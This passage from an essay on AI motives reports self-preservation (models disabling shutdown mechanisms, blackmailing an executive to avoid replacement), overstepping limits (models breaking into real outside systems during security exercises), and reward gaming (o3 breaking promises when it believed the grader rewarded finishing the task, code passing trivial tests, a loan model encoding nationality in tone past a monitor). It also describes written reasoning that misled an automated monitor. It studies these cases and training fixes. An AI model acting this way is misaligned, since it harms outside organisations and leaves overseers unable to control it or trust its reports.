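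Soares could also say that his prediction has not really been tested yet, because he had in mind large, original engineering projects. Models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked them to design new ways of evaluating AI, its staff found none of the proposals useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. We would learn much more about Soares's prediction from an agent that could run a company for a year than from one that can do three or four days of programming.

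### Experiments with shutdown and replacement

Other researchers have set up situations in which self-preservation or interference with people would be useful. In 2025, Palisade Research gave language models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and kept working, even when instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions, a model did this in up to 97% of runs.

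How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the prompt, including how clearly it told them to allow shutdown and whether it suggested that their own survival was at stake. Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected the models were confused about which instruction took priority, since they could not both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested.

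This looks like a search limited to one task. The models blocked the shutdown because it would have kept them from finishing the remaining problems, and they stopped blocking it when the prompt changed what counted as doing the job. A clearer instruction should have had less effect on a strong standing wish to survive, although a model that hid such a wish might also comply.

Anthropic's blackmail experiments, also from 2025, fit that explanation less well. Claude Opus 4 controlled a fictional company's email system and learned that an executive planned to replace it with another model and was having an affair. In 96% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. The prompt had given the model a goal that the company was abandoning, so blackmail could have been a means to that goal. But some models also used blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals. That could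 reflect a standing preference for survival, or it could be imitation, since compromising secrets and threatened machines are common in fiction.

Whether the model believed the situation was real made a large difference to its behavior. In a version where Claude Opus 4 considered whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the events were real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that they were a test. However, in the cases that came to light a year later, models did real damage while writing that nothing around them was real.

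### Break-ins during security exercises

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and published a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

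All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic analysed three of the incidents in depth, partly by re-running the models from points in the original records with altered evidence.

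| Model | What it did | How it read the evidence | What happened in re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software repository, from which 15 outside systems installed it | Kept writing that it was in a simulation | Stronger signs of reality made it admit possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
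| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Concluded that it was using a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped | It usually continued the attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised this |

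The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

These are small but real cases of instrumental convergence. The models gained access that their owners would not have allowed, because it was useful for finding a line of text. Mythos 5 also got around obstacles in the way Soares describes, and when one route to publishing its package failed, it found another. None of this requires a goal beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no sign of one. It also found no attempt by the models to hide their actions or coordinate with other agents. A model biding its time for a distant aim would also have had little reason to risk exposure for an exercise.

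The planner in the worked example could go wrong by giving conduct too little weight or by misjudging a plan's conduct. Opus 4.7 seems mostly to have misjudged its conduct, since evidence about authorisation changed what it did. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain. If it had acted only because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, stronger evidence against that belief should have changed its behaviour sooner. Instead, it wrote several times that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. A planner that gave little weight to real harm might write the same thing. Mythos 5 did give real harm some weight, because it stopped once there was no doubt that its surroundings were real.

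The example also assumed that mistakes about conduct were independent of how useful a plan was. Anthropic's findings cast doubt on this. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident, without the work that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that a system was real than the copy working on the task had been. Similarly, in a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after describing it as unethical. If working towards a result makes an AI more likely to excuse whatever achieves it, the AI will judge the most effective plans most leniently. Giving conduct more weight would then help less than it does in the example.

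The case against a hidden standing goal is weaker than it looks because much of it comes from the models' written reasoning. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that reasoning and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now says it relied too much on what the models wrote. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, and measurements of its internal activity weakly suggested that it was less confident than it sounded. Its reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which treated the surroundings as simulated and would have missed the incident. On the other hand, Anthropic's automated scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

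This also happened without a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

To compare models under the same conditions, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so in those runs they might have stopped if the target had been real, or they might have been using the same excuse as Mythos 5. All three models had to find a piece of secret text, and the newer ones could plan at least as well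 as Mythos 5, so weaker search is unlikely to explain their lower rate. Anthropic could not trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced it.

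## Whether training and reflection turn planners into agents that value only outcomes

The process that makes a planner capable may favour some motives over others, even if a capable planner can have motives of any kind. Developers usually reward an AI for getting results, which may strengthen any concern it has for results. An AI that starts out with mixed motives might also reflect on them, conclude that its scruples hinder it, and remove them.

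### What training for success strengthens

*Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that if reinforcement learning rewards only results, reasoning that is good at getting results should become more common. A commenter objected that developers could instead reward a good result only when the model reached it by principled reasoning. This would help only if the judge could tell what the model's reasons were, and Mythos 5's written reasoning misled an automated monitor during the 2026 break-ins.

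In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes contrasts this kind of training with imitation. Language models first learn to predict the next word of human writing, and then write the kind of words they have learned to predict. A model can pick up a habit of keeping promises because people in the text keep theirs, without anyone rewarding it for what the habit achieves. An AI that learns from success has no such reason to copy people's scruples. Byrnes thinks that if language models ever reach human-level general intelligence, reinforcement learning will determine much more of their behaviour and imitation much less. He expects this change to remove the reasons why today's models are not badly misaligned.

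Byrnes also considers a stronger version of the argument. Training selects for high reward, so enough of it should produce models that explicitly pursue high reward and nothing else. He replies that this depends on the reward function. He finds the argument frightening for the brain-like AIs he expects, because developers normally use "behaviourist" rewards, which depend on what an AI visibly does and brings about. He believes that human brains develop compassion and respect for norms through rewards that also depend on what a person is thinking. If so, a solution probably exists, but nobody has worked it out.

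Training can also spread a trait that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation is

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is 1 if an attempt has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, *w* is how strongly training reinforces the attempt, and the bars stand for averages. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming task. It cuts corners in four and works honestly in six, and three of each kind pass. If training made each kind of attempt as common as it is among the passes, corner-cutting would rise from 40% to 50% of attempts, even though the grader did not check for it.

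The paper demonstrates the effect in a small simulation. The researchers kept the reward function fixed and varied other settings, including how strongly an unrewarded trait correlated with the quality of an action. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread if no action showed it. So training for results wears away honesty when honest attempts earn less reward than dishonest ones, but not in every case. The engineer who will not cheat on an emissions test would earn less if her colleagues cheated and the examiners never caught them.

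Varied training may favour motives that apply to every task. Suppose a model trains for 10,000 rounds, divided equally among 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind can be useful in 100 of those rounds, but a tendency to work out what the grader wants could be useful in all 10,000. *Physics of RL* explores this with a mathematical toy model. In the model, reasoning about reward can be very rare at the start and still dominate by the end if the tasks are varied enough. The variety needed grows by about the same factor with each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning.

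Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. The framework similarly predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Like seeking reward, trying to do what users want by honest means is a motive that a model could use in all 10,000 rounds. The model would lose reward only where the grader rewarded something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that do as well as possible in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting might prevent them. Developers tell a model during training that it may exploit the grader, so doing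 so no longer conflicts with following instructions, and a model with good motives loses less reward relative to one that seeks it.

### Whether models learn to please their graders

It is hard to tell a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to do the task well, because both behave in the same way whenever the grader rewards good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the models believed about the grader:

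1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, blog posts and news articles, about a world in which the automated grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

Højmark and colleagues didn't just describe the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a model might not believe the description or might take it for a test. They needed the second authority because a model told only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too. In an early trial, a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style.

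They applied the method to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the work only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty | Believed the reverse |
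|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the late version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, it broke its promise about as often as it had before it saw any fake documents, but it nearly always kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar gap appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

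Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, while their handling of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed little. This makes it less likely that later versions were just better at learning from the documents. In the four main tests, the increase was large in two and smaller and less certain in the other two.

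Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Switching the grader's preferred coding style changed how often OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b used that style by an average of 33 percentage points. In a version trained to exploit its graders, the average change was 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, such training raised the average change from 2 points to 15.

This is some of the best evidence that training for success can weaken a conduct preference. The late version of o3 could keep a promise, but whether it did depended largely on what it thought would earn reward. Christiano predicted something like this when he said that a system that gets high reward in many situations is likely to want reward, or something that goes along with it. The concern for reward also seems to extend across tasks, so it is more like a standing goal than a target taken from a single prompt.

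The results are much weaker evidence that the model valued only outcomes. A grader can approve of conduct as well as results, and the late version behaved honestly when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues do not try to tell whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Either motive would produce the same figures. The difference would matter more when no grader was watching, because a model that wanted approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep behaving well.

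The experiment also separates the ability to plan from motive. The two late copies started from the same model and could plan equally well, but they had learned different things about who wanted what, and one broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. Reward-seeking did increase with ability during o3's training, but that was one training run, and equally able models can behave very differently.

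Other training runs may not have the same effect. During a course on AI safety, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reports that the effect did not appear. This suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks need not produce a reward-seeker, though it doesn't overturn the o3 result, since the models and their training differ.

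Newer models show signs of similar behaviour, though. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited training tasks differently from other tasks. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

### How a means can become an end

Training can also go wrong when people reward a step towards a goal as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her AI assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. In the first case it should cook them more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

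They use a three-state example to show how serious the confusion can be. The agent starts in a waiting state, where nothing happens. It can try to move to an intermediate state, but each attempt succeeds with only a small probability ε. It loses 1 point for every step it spends in the intermediate state. From there it can go on to the goal, which is worth *M* points, and then it returns to the waiting state.

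If *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, a trip to the goal takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points. Now suppose the designers mistakenly reward the intermediate state with 5 points a step, instead of subtracting 1, because they know it leads to the goal.

| What the agent does | True average per step | Average under the mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

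The agent that maximises the mistaken reward stays at the intermediate state forever, which is the worst thing it could do. The mistake was small compared with the 100 points for reaching the goal, but the agent can collect those 100 points only about once every 102 steps, while it can collect the 5 points at every step.

Developers could make this mistake without noticing, because people make choices with the future in mind. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and ask which they prefer. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people instead judge where each clip is likely to lead, the reward learned from single-step clips will match their estimate of future value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward will be a mixture of reward and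 estimated future value.

Something similar happened in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward favoured getting to the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists help these patients resist their compulsions for a minute at first, then for longer. An AI rewarded for each short success might keep producing short successes and never cure anyone, since a cured patient would stop coming.

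Power could become an end in the same way. Suppose a company rewards an AI for winning bigger budgets, because projects with bigger budgets usually do better. The AI might come to want bigger budgets even when they no longer help. That would be power-seeking but not instrumental convergence, because the AI would want the money for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues describe a case in which people want an AI to turn itself off and reward each step towards doing so. The AI may then have a reason to stay on and keep taking those steps.

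Their theorems describe what maximises a reward function, so they apply to a trained model only if it learns to maximise that function. The same process could also favour good conduct. A company might reward honesty only because it keeps customers, and end up with an AI that values honesty even when being honest drives customers away.

### Rewarding steps instead of results

Developers could try to avoid strengthening a concern for results by not rewarding later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to do this that still allows an AI to act with the future in mind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. With *r* for reward, *s* for the state, *a* for the action and γ for the weight on later rewards, the agent learns to choose

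$$a_i=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r(s_j,a_j)\Big)$$

MONA replaces the sum over future rewards with an overseer's approval:

$$a_i=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The agent can still learn to take the first step of a long project, but only if the overseer expects that step to be useful. It gets no reward for a sequence of moves that succeeds later in a way the overseer did not foresee.

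Although MONA rewards means, it avoids the trap in the three-state example. In the intermediate state, the agent compares staying with moving on. An overseer who understands the task will approve more of moving on, and the agent can't make up the difference by staying longer, because later approval doesn't count towards the present choice.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned reward when the code passed those tests. The ordinary version learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then poor code that passed them. The MONA version earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers trained each version ten times.

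In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary version learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality, but its average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The MONA version scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions hardly changed when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

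The third was a grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so hiding the hole from the camera and pushing in a second box raised the score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one of the boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

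These results suggest that developers can train an AI to act with foresight without rewarding it for reaching later results by whatever means work. The agent might know how to block the camera, but training would give it no reason to do so. But MONA does not determine what the agent ends up wanting. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model could still pursue a long-term scheme because of a "character" it acquired in some other way.

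The overseer must also avoid using real outcomes to decide what to approve. In one version of the loan experiment, approval for the rewritten application depended on what a fixed copy of the model then decided. The model learned to influence that copy through its tone, and the cheating came back. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing code that contains the expected answers. The agent still has a reason to make its next step look better to the overseer than it is.

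The main drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it will almost by definition get less of the measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. This did no harm in the programming task, because the measured reward was faulty. But when the reward is accurate, MONA discourages good plans along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

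This drawback is relevant to Byrnes's doubt that an AI with no concern for outcomes could have original ideas about alignment. MONA could still produce an AI better than any human at carrying out plans that people can recognise as good. But it would be least useful for finding plans that nobody else would have thought of, which Yudkowsky considers both the most dangerous and the most needed.

### Teaching a model how to behave

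Developers can also train for good conduct directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Giving advice is a different task from acting well, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

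Training directly on cases like those in the test was less useful, because it improved the model's test score but not its behaviour in separate audits. This fits the earlier comparison between an engineer who objects only to one kind of software and one who objects to deceiving examiners. A model that has learned the reasons for a rule can apply them to new cases.

Jack Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training failed to carry over. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can train preferences about conduct into a capable model, but can't yet count on those preferences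 to appear wherever they are needed.

A good score on a test of dilemmas also has more than one explanation. The late version of o3 kept its promises when it believed its grader rewarded honesty, and a model like that might do well in any test it recognised. Researchers could check whether training had given a model a real concern for honesty by changing its beliefs about the grader and seeing whether it stayed honest.

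### Whether reflection would remove conduct preferences

Suppose training produces an AI that cares about both results and conduct. As it becomes more capable, it may examine its motives, rewrite parts of itself or build a successor. According to what Byrnes calls the internal competition argument, its concern for results will prevail over its concern for conduct. Scruples keep the AI from achieving some results, so its concern for results gives it a reason to get rid of them. Its scruples may give it no comparable reason to reduce its concern for results.

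Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated. He objects to treating "optimisation pressure" as a force acting on the AI from outside, because the AI itself does the optimising, using whatever motives it has at the time. As in his 2021 proposal, an AI with enough concern for human control would reject a plan to delete that concern, because the concern would lower the plan's score. People sometimes protect their motives in this way. For example, someone may refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become a person who wants it.

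Gillen replied that whether an AI passes on a conduct preference depends on what the preference covers. An AI that wants more people to be alive will build a successor that wants the same, but an AI that objects only to committing murder itself may not care whether its successor commits one. In his view, conduct preferences need an extra mechanism to pass from one version of an AI to the next. A person might also be glad to lose their disgust at picking up insects if it kept getting in the way of their other goals.

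The battery planner from the worked example shows what is at stake. Its supervised plan succeeds with probability 0.80. Suppose it could instead write a successor with no conduct term, which would seize computers and succeed with probability 0.95. If the planner's conduct mark covers only its own actions, and it sees nothing wrong with writing a program, the two plans score

$$0.80+w \quad\text{and}\quad 0.95+w$$

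The planner builds the successor however large *w* is. If the mark also covers what the successor does, the second plan scores only 0.95, and the planner rejects it once *w* exceeds 0.15. Byrnes's reply therefore works only for a preference that extends to successors.

Byrnes suggested that the preferences he had in mind extend to the actions of other machines, since an AI that wants people to keep control continuously will want this whichever machine is acting. Even a preference about one's own conduct can cover what one's machines do. If he built a robot to murder a friend, he would have been a bad friend even though he didn't pull the trigger. Gillen agreed that preferences for the world to keep some property continuously would survive self-modification, but he would still call them consequentialist because they are about what happens in the world. By then the two disagreed mainly about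 the word "consequentialist", and neither was claiming that reflection would leave only preferences about the distant future.

The narrow refusals that Carlsmith recommends give an AI no reason to want power, but an AI that wants people to remain in control, whatever any machine does, could want power to protect that control. A conduct preference broad enough to still apply when the AI builds successors may therefore bring back some of the convergence on power-seeking it was meant to prevent, unless it also counts the AI's own interference as a loss of control.

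Another critic thought that Byrnes had not specified how the AI would combine its motives. An AI that uses one scoring rule in some situations and a different rule in others will be unstable, because while it is using the first rule, it has a reason to make itself use that rule all the time. For example, the battery planner might count conduct when it deals with people but treat the maintenance of its own code as a technical job, scored on success alone. It would then delete the conduct term during maintenance. The critic also worried about vague concepts. If an AI's idea of human control is inconsistent, the AI might end up making most of its decisions based on its clearer concern for results. It could also try to improve the idea and break the version that had been keeping it safe.

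Byrnes admitted he couldn't express the concept mathematically, and said nobody else could either. He meant to rebut an argument that this line of research was doomed, not to offer a plan that would work. The critic took the failure of past attempts at MIRI as evidence that the problem is hard. Both were reasoning about imagined agents. Experiments such as those on o3 do not test what a model would do if it could redesign itself.

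Byrnes is also concerned, in the same essay, because he expects future AIs to keep learning while they work, as people do, and to change as they encounter new ideas and options. After months of this, an AI with good intentions today could in effect become a different AI without ever considering a plan to give those intentions up. His reply to the internal competition argument covers only changes that the AI foresees and can reject.
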